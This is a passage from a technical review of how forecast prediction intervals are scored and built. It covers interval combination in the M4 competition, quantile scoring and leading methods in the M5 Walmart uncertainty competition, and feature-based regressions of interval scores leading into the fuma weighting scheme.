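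Coverage also depends on when the forecast begins. When Castle and colleagues varied the start date by holding back different numbers of observations, coverage changed perhaps more than expected. If the 23,000 yearly series were independent, the standard error of coverage at a single horizon would be only 0.14 percentage points. But many economic series go through the same recessions and recoveries, so their intervals miss at the same time. A difference of half a percentage point between two M4 entries might well have disappeared if the contest had ended a year earlier.

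### Combining the submitted intervals

Grushka-Cockayne and Jose (2020), in *Combining prediction intervals in the M4 competition*, examined the twenty valid sets of intervals and concluded that the entrants had, overall, failed to estimate uncertainty properly. They then tested six simple ways of combining the intervals, none of which requires knowing the outcomes in advance.

Suppose five entrants give these intervals for one month's sales: 440–520, 450–580, 460–540, 465–535 and 480–560. Averaging the bounds gives 459–547, and taking their medians gives 460–540. The envelope runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound, 440–580. Interior trimming drops the bounds nearest the middle, here the lower bound of 480 and the upper bound of 520, and averages the rest, which gives 454–554. This interval is wider than the simple average, so interior trimming can compensate when most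 entrants are overconfident.

Combining intervals improved both calibration and accuracy. Averaging the bounds is easy and did quite well on large data sets, while the median and interior trimming were robust across all 100,000 series. These results support the combinations among the leading entries, but the yearly data add a qualification. The median of twenty varied entries, some tuned on held-back observations, differs from the median of four models whose formulas all leave out the same sources of uncertainty.

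### Criticism of the data and the single level

Removing the names and dates kept entrants from looking up the answers, but it also took away information that a company would have about its own sales. Castle and colleagues object that it ruled out expert judgement and the use of related series as explanatory variables. The series also end at different dates, so a method trained on all of them may learn from one series about a recession that began after another series ended. Castle and colleagues warn that this can happen inadvertently and would produce forecasts that nobody could have made at the time. They do not say how much it affected the M4 results.

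The selection of series limits the results too. Every observation in M4 is positive, so the competition offers no evidence on intermittent series, although spare parts and other slow-moving products fill much of a typical warehouse. Weekly, daily and hourly series make up only 5% of the data. Smyl admits concentrating on the other 95%, and the winning method's point forecasts were less accurate on daily and weekly series as a result. In *The M4 Forecasting Competition*, Brundage (2019) welcomed the contest on behalf of forecasters at Google but said it differed from the problems they work on.

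Hyndman wanted entrants to submit full forecast distributions. Makridakis replied in *M4 Forecasting Competition* that this would have excluded more than 95% of methods, since most could not produce even an interval. This concern was reasonable in 2018, when fewer than half of the valid entries included intervals.

M4 tested only 95% intervals. Results for 50% and 80% intervals could differ because the errors on M4 series look normal in the middle but not in the tails. MSIS and the ACD also do not show whether the misses fall above or below the interval. Smyl reports that outcomes exceeded the winning hybrid network's upper bounds less often than they fell below its lower ones, even though its total coverage was almost exactly 95%. Its upper bounds were therefore somewhat too high, and the upper bound is the one that matters to a planner deciding how much stock to hold.

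A 95% level also makes misses rare. A perfectly calibrated method would miss, on average, 0.3 of the six forecasts for a yearly series and 0.9 of the eighteen for a monthly one. Researchers therefore cannot tell from M4 whether the intervals for any one series were well calibrated. They have to pool many series with similar features, but the official tables group series only by frequency and field.

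## The M5 uncertainty competition: nine quantiles of retail sales

M4 had no series with zeros and tested only one interval for each forecast. Its successor, M5, used daily sales from Walmart, where most products sell nothing in a given store on most days. It ran from March 2 to June 30, 2020, as two contests on the same data, one for point forecasts and one for uncertainty. *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (de Rezende, Egert and colleagues, 2021) describes the entry that came sixth of 909 in the uncertainty contest.

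The data cover 3,049 foods, household goods and hobby products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin. Teams received up to 1,941 days of sales, starting on January 29, 2011, and forecast the next 28 days, from May 23 to June 19, 2016. Unlike in M4, they knew the dates. They also had prices, a calendar of holidays and sporting events, and the days when shoppers in each state could use food benefits.

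The competition has 42,840 series at twelve levels. The lowest level has 30,490 series, one for each product in each store. Adding up each product's sales across the stores in each state gives 9,147 series, and adding them up across all ten stores gives 3,049. The other nine levels have only 154 series combined, such as the sales of a department, a whole store, or all products in all stores.

Forecasters can add up expected sales across stores, but they cannot add up quantiles. Suppose a product's sales in each of ten stores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 20 units. The upper bound of a 95% interval is 39 units above the forecast in each store, and adding the ten bounds puts the total 392 units above its forecast. But high sales in one store partly offset low sales in another, so the upper bound for the total should be only 124 units above the forecast. The teams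 therefore needed separate quantiles for every level.

*The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) lists the nine quantiles: 0.5%, 2.5%, 16.5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 83.5%, 97.5% and 99.5%. These are the median and the bounds of the central 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals.

### How WSPL turns nine quantiles into one score

The weighted scaled pinball loss (WSPL) starts with the pinball loss for each quantile on each day. For an interval with nominal coverage 1 − α, the pinball losses at its two endpoints add up to α/2 times its interval score. The interval scores therefore have weights of 0.25 for the 50% interval, 0.165 for the 67% interval, 0.025 for the 95% interval and 0.005 for the 99% interval. The median adds half its absolute error.

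For example, suppose a store forecasts median sales of 2 units for a product and then sells 5.

| Forecast | Value | Interval score | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 | – | – | 1.500 |
| 50% interval | 1–3 | 10.00 | 0.25 | 2.500 |
| 67% interval | 0–4 | 10.06 | 0.165 | 1.660 |
| 95% interval | 0–7 | 7.00 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| 99% interval | 0–9 | 9.00 | 0.005 | 0.045 |

The losses add up to 5.88, or an average of 0.65 per quantile. The organisers averaged this figure over the 28 days and divided it by the typical day-to-day change in past sales. If that change were 2 units and every day had the same loss, the series would score 0.33.

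The organisers then weighted each series in proportion to the dollar value of its sales over the last 28 days of the training data (Nasios and Vogklis, 2023, *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting*). Each of the twelve levels has the same total weight, so the product-store series make up almost three quarters of the data but only about 8% of the score (Vermorel, *Number One at the SKU Level in the M5 Forecasting Competition*). The single series for total sales also counts for 8%, and the 154 series at the top nine levels count for 75%.

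The wide intervals contribute little to the score even though their interval scores tend to be larger. The table compares the results a perfect forecaster of normal errors would get with those de Rezende and colleagues actually got.

| Part of the forecast | Share of score, perfect normal forecast | Share of score, sixth-placed entry |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| 50% interval | 37.9% | 37.0% |
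| 67% interval | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| 95% interval | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| 99% interval | 1.7% | 2.5% |

If forecast errors are normally distributed, 95% intervals that cover only 90% of outcomes would score about 6% worse than the best possible in M4. In M5, the same mistake would raise WSPL by only 0.4% if the other quantiles were right. If the 99% intervals were 10% too narrow, they would miss twice as often as intended, but WSPL would rise by less than 0.1%. But halving the width of the 99% intervals would reduce their coverage to 80% and raise WSPL by almost 5%.

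This emphasis on the middle of the distribution doesn't suit every use of the forecasts. Vermorel, whose company Lokad employed the sixth-placed team, argues that supply chain costs come mostly from unexpectedly high or low demand. *Product sales probabilistic forecasting*, by Spiliotis, Makridakis and colleagues, argues that setting safety stocks requires the right-hand part of the sales distribution, and uses the M5 data to test new methods for estimating it. A retailer choosing between such methods would want to compare their losses at the upper quantiles separately.

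### Larger gains for total sales than for single products

The winning entry had a WSPL of 0.154, the runner-up 0.159 and the sixth-placed entry 0.162. *M5 Competition Uncertainty* (Ziel, 2021) identifies ARIMA as the best of the organisers' benchmarks. De Rezende and colleagues' comparisons imply that ARIMA scored about 0.205, so the winner's score was about 25% lower.

The next table shows how scores differed between levels, omitting four of the intermediate levels. The last column, from Kolassa's *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* (2021), is for a method that uses the quantiles of each series' entire past as the forecast for every future day.

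| Level | Series | WSPL, sixth-placed entry | Improvement on ARIMA | WSPL, historical quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 1 | 0.081 | 49% | 0.501 |
| States | 3 | 0.097 | 34% | 0.465 |
| Stores | 10 | 0.119 | 27% | 0.484 |
| Departments | 7 | 0.121 | 28% | 0.502 |
| Departments within stores | 70 | 0.175 | 13% | 0.464 |
| Products | 3,049 | 0.304 | 6% | 0.387 |
| Products within states | 9,147 | 0.274 | 8% | 0.339 |
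| Products within stores | 30,490 | 0.264 | 13% | 0.312 |

The sixth-placed entry was the best at the product-store level, where it still improved on ARIMA by only 13%. Historical quantiles were competitive with the top 50 entries at that level, but their score for total sales was six times that of the sixth-placed entry.

Aggregation explains much of this contrast. Random variation in the sales of individual products largely cancels out in a total, while the effects of the weekly pattern, holidays and benefit days remain because they affect many products at once. A model that uses the calendar can therefore predict much of the variation in total sales. For a product that sells once or twice a week, most of the variation is random, so no method can predict it.

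The random part does not cancel completely. If 30,000 product-store series each averaged one unit a day, with independent errors that had a standard deviation of 2 units, a 95% interval for the total would extend only 2.3% to either side of the forecast. Nasios and Vogklis, who came third, tested on past data and chose an interval extending 7.8% to either side for total sales. Much of the uncertainty in the total therefore probably comes from errors that many products share, such as underestimating sales in a busy week.

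Historical quantiles do badly at the top of the hierarchy partly because they give sales in 2011 as much weight as sales in 2016. Kolassa also calculated them separately for each day of the week, but the score for total sales was no better (0.507). Changes in the level of sales over the five years therefore probably mattered more than the weekly pattern.

The scaling also makes the top levels look easier. The denominator compares each day with the day before rather than with the same day a week earlier, so a predictable weekly pattern makes it larger. A perfect forecast of independent normal errors would have a WSPL of about 0.165. If a weekly pattern doubled the typical change from one day to the next, the perfect score would fall to 0.083, although the future would be just as uncertain.

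Zeros alone do not explain the high scores at the bottom level. If a product sells one unit on a random 20% of days and nothing on the others, a perfect forecast scores about 0.17, close to the score for normally distributed errors. The actual scores of 0.26 to 0.30 suggest that demand for many products also shifted over time in ways the forecasts did not capture.

The gains also differed by quantile. Averaged over all levels, de Rezende and colleagues' loss was lower than ARIMA's by the following percentages.

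| Quantile | 0.5% | 2.5% | 16.5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 83.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 5% | 22% | 28% | 27% | 22% | 17% | 14% | 13% | 23% |

The improvement was smallest at the lowest quantile. That quantile is zero for most individual products, so a better model can improve the forecast only slightly.

### How the leading teams produced their quantiles

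Most of the leading entries used gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts past days into groups based on criteria such as whether the day was a Saturday and whether the product sold more than two units a day last month, then predicts one number for each group. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. One model can learn from thousands of products, which helps with those that have sold only a few times.

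An ordinary boosted model gives a single number for each day. *Forecasting with trees* (Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the top teams got quantile forecasts from such models in one of two ways. Some trained the trees to minimise the pinball loss for each quantile. Others made a point forecast and used past errors to set the quantiles around it.

Training separately for each quantile can produce impossible results, such as a 75% quantile below the median. Ziel notes that forecasting a full distribution avoids this problem because all the quantiles come from the same distribution.

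Lainder and Wolfinger (2022) describe the winning team's approach in *Forecasting with gradient boosted trees*. They warn that boosted trees are prone to overfitting and to leakage, in which information from the future enters the training data. Their remedies include careful tuning and cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from training.

Nasios and Vogklis trained boosted trees and neural networks to predict each product's sales in each store, and combined the predictions with a weighted geometric average. They used this point forecast as the median and multiplied it by a fixed factor for each quantile and level, choosing the factors to minimise WSPL on the last 28 days of the available data. These are the factors for a 95% interval.

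| Level | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Departments within stores | 0.79 | 1.21 |
| Products | 0.42 | 1.72 |
| Products within stores | 0.06 | 3.55 |

As the series get smaller, the intervals become wider relative to sales and more lopsided. For a product with median sales of 2 units in one store, the factors give an interval from 0.1 to 7.1 units.

Fixed factors don't account for differences between series at the same level. One product might sell about 2 units every day, while another sells 14 units on one day and none for the next six. If the point forecast for both is 2 units a day, both get the same interval. Nasios and Vogklis therefore corrected the product-store quantiles using each product's own history. They gave the factor-based quantile only 20% of the weight. They gave 70% to quantiles of daily sales over the past year and the past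 28 days, with more weight on the recent ones, and the last 10% to quantiles of weekly sales. For products within states, they gave the correction only 9% of the weight.

They credit this correction with lifting them to a prize-winning place. Combining different models had already improved their rank by almost 90 places. Both steps are simple. Because of time limits, they tuned the quantiles on only one past month, although they had tested their point forecasts on three.

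After the competition, Januschowski and colleagues tested another method that uses actual past sales. They grouped past cases for which the winning model from the point-forecast contest had made similar forecasts. To forecast the 97.5% quantile for a new day, they took the 97.5% quantile of actual sales in the group whose forecasts were similar to that day's. The width and skew of an interval can therefore change with expected sales. At the product-store level, the method's average loss was in the range of the top five entries.

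De Rezende and colleagues placed sixth without using machine learning. They estimated how sales in each department of each store changed with the month, the day of the week, the day of the month and special events. They divided each product's sales by these effects and applied exponential smoothing to get its current level. For each future day, they multiplied the level by the expected effects and drew a random sales figure from a negative binomial distribution, which allows counts to vary more than a Poisson distribution does. They then used the simulated figure to update the level for the following day.

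The team repeated this 10,000 times to get 10,000 possible sales paths for every product in every store, and calculated the quantiles from them. To forecast a product's sales across several stores, they added up the stores' simulated paths, treating the stores as independent.

This independence may be one reason why their gains over ARIMA were smaller for products across all stores than for products in single stores. Suppose ten stores have equally uncertain sales, with a correlation of 0.2 between the forecast errors of any two stores. Treating the errors as independent makes the interval for total sales only 60% as wide as it should be. If the errors are normal, a nominal 95% interval would then cover about 76% of outcomes.

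### Counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution

About 68% of daily sales at the product-store level were zero, according to Nasios and Vogklis. De Rezende and colleagues classify 73% of the product-store series as intermittent, meaning that sales are infrequent but fairly similar in size. Another 17% are lumpy, with infrequent sales of very different sizes. Only 7% are smooth, and 3% are erratic, with frequent sales that vary greatly in size.

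Ziel shows that most of the series are also overdispersed, meaning their variance exceeds their mean, whereas the two are equal in a Poisson distribution. For a product with mean sales of half a unit a day, a Poisson distribution gives a 61% chance of no sales and a 97.5% quantile of 2 units. A negative binomial distribution with the same mean and three times the variance gives a 76% chance of no sales and a 97.5% quantile of 4. If the negative binomial is correct, sales will exceed the Poisson quantile on about 6% of days instead of 2.5%.

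Yet Ziel found almost no difference in average pinball loss between the two distributions when they used the same predictors. The Poisson model improved on ARIMA by 8.1% and the negative binomial by 8.4%. Most of the gain came from the median and the 75% quantile. The average over nine quantiles is a poor measure of accuracy in the upper tail, so similar averages do not mean that both models would set equally good stock levels.

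Ziel also grouped the products by seven features, including average sales, share of zeros and persistence, and used a statistical criterion to choose a distribution for each group. This raised the improvement over ARIMA to 10.5%. The best distribution differed between groups, and only about 6% of products had enough extra zeros to justify a zero-inflated Poisson distribution.

The wrong distribution can do much more damage. Januschowski and colleagues trained the neural network DeepAR on the product-store series with two distributions. They report a form of pinball loss in which lower is better.

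| Quantile | Student's t | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.766 | 0.705 |
| 97.5% | 0.430 | 0.202 |
| 99.5% | 0.310 | 0.074 |

The software's default was Student's t distribution, which is symmetric and continuous. Changing it to the negative binomial reduced the loss by 8% at the median and by more than three quarters at the 99.5% quantile.

Kolassa makes a related criticism of the organisers' benchmarks, which assume normal errors and so can give fractional or negative quantiles for counts. But when Kolassa fitted count distributions to each product's whole history, ARIMA still appeared to do better at the product-store level. Kolassa suggests that following changes in sales over time may matter more than using a distribution designed for counts. The sixth-placed entry followed these changes and also used a count distribution.

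### When 95% coverage is too low

For most product-store series, all four intervals have a lower bound of zero. As with other intermittent series, correct 95% intervals then cover at least 97.5% of outcomes. If the 95% intervals covered exactly 95% of outcomes, their upper bounds would be too low, and sales would exceed them on 5% of days, twice as often as intended.

It is therefore better to examine each quantile separately. *Evaluating quantile forecasts in the M5 uncertainty competition* (Chen, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) does this, comparing the entries' performance by quantile and aggregation level with theoretical predictions. WSPL does not measure coverage, so a low WSPL does not guarantee that each quantile has the right share of outcomes below it.

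The losses that Januschowski and colleagues report for three leading entries give some indirect evidence about the bounds at the product-store level. This loss is usually defined as twice the pinball loss divided by total sales, so a forecast of zero for every product would score exactly twice the quantile level, for example 0.010 at the 0.5% quantile.

| Quantile | Zero for every product | Winner | Runner-up | Third |
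|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.019 |
| 2.5% | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| 16.5% | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.338 | 0.334 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| 97.5% | 1.950 | 0.182 | 0.197 | 0.193 |
| 99.5% | 1.990 | 0.055 | 0.077 | 0.074 |

The winner's forecasts of the two lowest quantiles did no better than zeros everywhere, and were probably zero for nearly every product. The second- and third-placed entries did worse than zeros at all three low quantiles. Their lower bounds must often have been too high, so days without sales fell below the interval.

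The runner-up had a better median forecast than the winner but a higher average loss at this level. The 95% and 99% intervals account for more than half of the difference, but only about a tenth of the winner's total loss. Small errors in the wide intervals hardly affect WSPL, but some of the best teams made large errors on these series.

Even accurate quantiles of sales can understate demand. When a product is out of stock, the store records no sales, no matter how many customers wanted it. De Rezende and colleagues left stock-outs out of their model because they could not estimate the effect properly from the data. A retailer that used such a model to set its orders could understock the products that run out most often.

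Better quantile forecasts may not change how much a store orders. Kolassa found that, of 929 products at a European retailer, the store could order only 18% one unit at a time. The most common pack size was 12. If a store with empty shelves can order only packs of 12, it will order one pack whether the 97.5% quantile is 5 units or 9. Kolassa therefore expects small improvements in WSPL to have little effect on everyday stock levels.

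### One retailer and one month

The ranking depended on how the organisers measured success. Ord (2022) examines that choice in *The uncertainty track*, as well as how purpose-built methods compared with the benchmarks. De Rezende and colleagues came sixth by WSPL but had the third-best average rank in a separate statistical comparison of the methods. They would have come first if the ranking had counted only product-store series.

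*A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (Hewamalage, 2021) found that M5's evaluation gave less stable rankings than other measures, mainly because of its aggregation and scaling. Weighting by price also made the rankings less stable. A close finish in M5 is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

The single test month adds to this uncertainty. The score for total sales depends on only 28 outcomes. A perfect 95% interval would miss 1.4 of them on average, and a perfect 99% interval 0.28, so this series is too short to judge the coverage of either. The product-store level has more than 850,000 outcomes, but one unusually busy week can affect thousands of them at once.

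A shared error of this kind also affected the point forecast contest. Nasios and Vogklis found afterwards that they would have won it by multiplying all their forecasts by 0.97. The test month did not include Thanksgiving or Christmas, when errors in a holiday effect would matter most.

Researchers disagree about how far the results apply to other retailers. Kolassa argues that Walmart is unusually easy to forecast because it relies on steady low prices instead of frequent promotions. Promotions change the mean and variance of demand, so a retailer that runs many of them may need intervals that widen before each one. But *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* finds only minor differences between the features of the M5 series and those of sales at the grocery retailer Corporación Favorita and a large Greek supermarket chain.

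*Scalable probabilistic forecasting in retail with gradient boosted trees* (Long, Bui and colleagues, 2024) describes e-commerce data as larger and more intermittent than the M5 data. Its method forecasts sales at a higher level, then divides those forecasts among individual products, which avoids training a model on hundreds of thousands of highly intermittent series.

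## Regressing interval scores on the features of a series

The M4 competition reported interval scores by frequency, and the M5 competition reported them by level of aggregation. Such groups differ from each other in several ways; M4's yearly and monthly series, for example, also differ in length and forecast horizon. A regression can estimate how the score changes with one feature while the others are held fixed.

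Researchers had long used features to improve point forecasts. Li and colleagues trace the idea to the 1970s and mention a 1992 study by Collopy and Armstrong, who wrote 99 rules that used 18 features to combine forecasts. Wang and colleagues believed they were the first to use features for forecast uncertainty. They generated 80,000 artificial series, computed 95% intervals for each with eight methods, and regressed the logarithm of each method's MSIS on the features.

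### Artificial series with the features of M4

Wang and colleagues wanted to keep the real M4 series for a later test, so they fitted their regressions to series from *GRATIS*. They generated 20,000 yearly, 20,000 quarterly and 40,000 monthly series, with the same horizons as M4 and lengths drawn at random from those of the M4 series.

GRATIS builds each series from a mixture of one to five autoregressions. At every step, it picks one of these components at random, with fixed probabilities, to produce the next value. The variance of the next value is

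Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖμₖ² − (Σ wₖμₖ)²

where wₖ is the probability of picking component k, μₖ is that component's forecast and σₖ is the standard deviation of its error. Suppose there are two equally likely components, each with an error standard deviation of 1. If both forecast 0, the variance is 1. If one forecasts −3 and the other 3, the variance is 10 and the distribution has two peaks. The forecasts depend on recent values, so the uncertainty changes as the series moves. A standard ARIMA interval, which assumes normal errors with constant variance, cannot allow for this.

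GRATIS also draws new parameters for every series. Each component has a 90% chance of modeling changes instead of levels, so about 98% of the series include at least one component in which shocks never fade. The values are continuous, so none of the series are intermittent.

Kang, Hyndman and Li checked how well such series represent M4 by reducing the features to a two-dimensional map and dividing it into 900 squares. Squares that contained an M4 series but no artificial one made up 1.7% of the map for yearly data, 1.3% for quarterly data and 3.0% for monthly data. Few M4 series therefore lie far from all the artificial ones. But a square counts as covered if it contains just one artificial series, even if it also contains thousands of M4 series.

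### One additive model for each method

Five of the eight methods appeared in the M4 results: naive, seasonal naive, Theta, ETS and automatically selected ARIMA. The sixth is a random walk with drift. The seventh, TBATS, is a form of exponential smoothing that describes seasonality with sine and cosine waves and allows for autocorrelated errors. The last, STL-AR, removes the seasonal pattern with an STL decomposition and fits an autoregression to the rest.

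The 42 features are those Montero-Manso and colleagues used to weight their point forecasts in M4. They include length, strength of trend and seasonality, several autocorrelations, lumpiness, and the smoothing parameters of fitted exponential smoothing models. Wang and colleagues replaced the seasonal period (1, 4 or 12) with two yes-or-no variables, giving 43 predictors.

They fitted a generalised additive model for each method. This is a regression that adds up a separate curve for each predictor instead of a straight line. With the usual link function for a response that can take any value, the model for method j and series i is

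expected log MSISᵢⱼ = βⱼ₀ + βⱼ₁F₁ᵢ + βⱼ₂F₂ᵢ + βⱼ₃F₃ᵢ + sⱼ₁(F₄ᵢ) + … + sⱼ₄₀(F₄₃ᵢ)

F₁ to F₃ are yes-or-no variables that describe the seasonal period, and F₄ to F₄₃ are the other features. Each s is a smooth curve built from simple functions, with a penalty on sharp bends so that it does not follow the noise. Generalised cross-validation sets the strength of the penalty by estimating how well the model would predict series left out of the fit.

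Each curve shows the partial effect of its feature, meaning how expected log MSIS changes with that feature while the others stay fixed. Because the scale is logarithmic, a difference in height corresponds to a ratio of scores, so if a curve falls by 0.3 between two values of a feature, the typical MSIS is 26% lower at the second value.

The logarithm also reduces the influence of very large scores. Suppose one method scores 10 on each of 100 series, while another scores 6 on 99 series and 600 on the last. The first has the better average MSIS, 10 against 11.9, and would rank higher in M4. On the logarithmic scale, the second does better, with a geometric mean score of 6.3. The curves therefore describe ordinary series better than they describe the rare large misses that can decide a competition.

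### Effects shared by all methods and effects that differ

MSIS falls along similar curves for all eight methods as the first autocorrelation rises. Wang and colleagues attribute ARIMA's improvement to its ability to capture autocorrelation. This can't be the whole explanation, because the naive method improves similarly without estimating any autocorrelation.

Theory suggests the opposite for simple yearly series, since even ideal intervals have a higher MSIS on a random walk than on white noise. On a long series from a first-order autoregression, the naive method's expected MSIS over six yearly steps also rises, from 9.0 when φ is 0 (white noise) to 10.6 when φ is 1 (a random walk). Steady growth is one possible reason for the actual result, because it raises both the first autocorrelation and the typical past change by which MSIS is divided. The regression includes measures of trend, but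 it may not completely separate their effects from those of autocorrelation.

As seasonality gets stronger, MSIS rises slightly and then falls substantially for ARIMA, ETS and TBATS, while it rises overall for the other five methods. Wang and colleagues therefore prefer ARIMA, ETS and TBATS for strongly seasonal series.

This is easy to explain for the naive method and the random walk with drift, which ignore seasonality. Their errors include the whole seasonal swing, while the year-on-year changes in the denominator of MSIS leave most of it out. The result is more surprising for seasonal naive, but the way GRATIS creates seasonality may explain it. GRATIS applies seasonal differencing to 40% of components, and ordinary differencing to 90% of those. Many strongly seasonal series therefore also have a level that drifts, and seasonal naive forecasts use the level from a year earlier. Seasonal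 naive might do much better than these curves suggest on products with a stable level and a changing seasonal pattern.

Wang and colleagues name ten features whose curves differ enough between methods to help choose one:

- strength of seasonality, and the positions of the seasonal peak and trough
- the first autocorrelation of the changes in the series
- lumpiness and a measure of changing variance
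- nonlinearity
- three fitted smoothing parameters.

They plot the curves and describe a few, but do not give the size of each effect. Nonlinearity and changing variance may matter partly because GRATIS produces both whenever the components of a mixture differ.

A feature can help choose a method only if its effect differs between methods. To compare two methods on a series, a forecaster subtracts one predicted log MSIS from the other, which cancels any effect they share. In the table's invented example, a higher first autocorrelation lowers the predicted log MSIS of both ARIMA and Theta by 0.3, while stronger seasonality lowers ARIMA's by 0.4 and raises Theta's by 0.2.

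| Series | Predicted MSIS, ARIMA | Predicted MSIS, Theta |
|---|---|---|
| Original series | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Higher first autocorrelation | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Stronger seasonality | 5.4 | 8.5 |

Theta stays ahead by the same ratio after the change in autocorrelation, so there is no reason to switch, but the change in seasonality makes ARIMA the better choice.

The subtraction also cancels the denominator of MSIS and the score of an ideal interval, since neither depends on the method. Differences between the curves are therefore more reliable evidence than a rise or fall that all the curves share.

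### Three causes of the same score

Even a real difference in MSIS does not show whether coverage or width is responsible. The table uses the door-handle sales again, forecast one month ahead with normal errors. The expected interval score is 36% higher in each of the last three rows than in the first.

| 95% interval | Standard deviation of errors | Coverage | Width | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
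| Correct | 20 | 95% | 78 | 94 |
| Too narrow | 20 | 80% | 51 | 127 |
| Too wide | 20 | 99.8% | 127 | 127 |
| Correct, but sales are harder to predict | 27 | 95% | 106 | 127 |

If a feature raised a method's score by 36%, the planner might need to widen the intervals, narrow them or leave them alone. Wang and colleagues reported coverage errors for the combined intervals they later built from these regressions, but did not relate coverage to features.

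Their curves probably reflect width more than coverage. If misses were independent, intervals with exactly 95% coverage would contain all six outcomes for 74% of yearly series. For those series, MSIS is the average width divided by the typical past change. Misses would affect only the remaining 26%, and the logarithm reduces their influence further.

### Correlated features and artificial data

Varying one feature while holding the others fixed can describe a series that hardly ever occurs. In a long first-order autoregression, for example, raising φ from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the first autocorrelation by the same amount, and it also raises the sum of the first ten squared autocorrelations, a common feature, from 3.7 to 5.9. When features move together like this, the regression has little data for separating their effects, and the shape of the curve for a single feature can be misleading even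 if the model predicts well.

Another limitation is that the additive form assumes persistence multiplies the typical MSIS by the same factor for a series of 15 observations as for one of 300. In theory, persistence reduces coverage most in short series, where the estimate of φ is most biased. Testing this would require an interaction term between persistence and length. The model also uses the same curves for all frequencies, although persistence affects MSIS differently in monthly data, where the denominator uses yearly changes. For ideal intervals on a random walk, the expected MSIS is 10.6 over six yearly steps and 5.0 over eighteen monthly ones.

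Finally, the artificial series may favour some methods. GRATIS generates them from autoregressive models, often with differencing, and these models are closely related to ARIMA. Wang and colleagues found that ARIMA did well on the artificial series at every frequency. But on M4's real yearly series, its average MSIS was 46.2, worse than the 42.8 of a random walk with drift. ETS had the best average of the eight methods, at 34.9. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from box plots, which show the typical series, and the second is an average, which a few extreme forecasts can dominate. Still, combinations weighted by these regressions did well on M4, so some of the information in the curves carries over to real series.

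### Separate regressions for coverage and width

A researcher could separate the three causes by replacing the regression of log MSIS with two others. The first would estimate the probability that an outcome falls inside the interval, given the features and the horizon. The second would model the logarithm of the interval's width.

Series that are harder to predict need wider intervals, so the second regression should compare each interval's width with an ideal width. For artificial series, the researcher knows the process and can simulate thousands of futures from the same past, then take their 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles as the ideal interval. The response would be the logarithm of the ratio of actual to ideal width. In the table above, this ratio would be 0.65 for the interval that is too narrow, 1.6 for the one that is too wide and 1 for the series that is harder to predict.

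Measuring differences in coverage takes more data than measuring differences in width because misses are rare. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 95% coverage in one group of series and 93% in another, each group must have about 2,200 independent outcomes. The 80,000 artificial series have a million outcomes for each method, which would be enough even though outcomes from the same series are related.

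*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) gives a general way to run the first regression. The method trains a classifier to predict from the features whether each outcome fell inside its interval. If coverage is 95% for every combination of features, no classifier can do better on average than always predicting a 95% chance. If one does better on new data, coverage must vary with the features or be wrong overall. The size of the improvement gives a cautious estimate of the average coverage error, and the method can separate over-coverage from under-coverage. For the calm and volatile series with 100% and 90% coverage, the average error is five percentage points, although pooled coverage is exactly 95%.

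Their method is not specific to time series and assumes independent cases, so a researcher applying it to forecasts should keep all the outcomes of a series together when splitting the data for training and testing. Running a separate regression for each bound would also help because, as *t₀* (2026), a paper on a pretrained forecasting model, points out, an interval can have the right coverage even if both its bounds are off in the same direction.

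No published study appears to have regressed both the coverage and the width of statistical prediction intervals on the features of the series. The closest early work concerns intervals that people set by judgement. *Time series characteristics and the widths of judgemental confidence intervals* (O'Connor and Lawrence, 1992) used regressions in two studies to relate such intervals to the characteristics of the series. In an earlier experiment, *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, 350 MBA students forecast 18 series that differed in trend, randomness and presentation. Compared with intervals from a simple regression, the students' intervals depended strongly on the trend but too little on the randomness, which should have mattered most.

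More recent studies cover parts of the question. *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* fits a generalised additive mixed model to the scores of 181,851 COVID-19 forecasts from 47 models to estimate how the type of model affects the score, which again combines coverage and width. *It's TIME* (2026), a benchmark of pretrained models, compares series with and without particular features, but it uses accuracy scores to do so. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* measures calibration separately, but groups forecasts by horizon and predicted value instead of by features of the series.

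*Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2026) splits the interval score into width and a penalty for misses, then compares coverage between outcomes with small and large forecast errors. This grouping is hard to interpret. If the error variance is constant, perfect 95% intervals cover only half of the 10% of outcomes with the largest errors, because that group contains all the misses. A forecaster also cannot know an outcome's group in advance, but does know the features when making the forecast.

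Ebrahim and colleagues come closest for statistical methods, because they report coverage by type and length of series, and widths for the series with a break. On those series, the coverage and widths show that the classical intervals scored worse because they were too wide, not because they missed too often.

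## Building intervals by weighting methods according to features

The regressions in the last section predict the MSIS of each of eight forecasting methods on a new series. Wang and colleagues use these predictions to combine the eight methods' intervals into one, a procedure they call fuma (forecast uncertainty based on model averaging).

### From predicted scores to one interval

Fuma first gives each method a weight:

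z = (average predicted log MSIS − the method's predicted log MSIS) / standard deviation of predicted log MSIS

weight = exp(z) / sum of exp(z) over the eight methods

The average and standard deviation are over the eight methods for that series. The second line is the softmax function, a standard way to turn any set of numbers into weights that add up to 1. A method with a lower predicted MSIS gets a higher weight.

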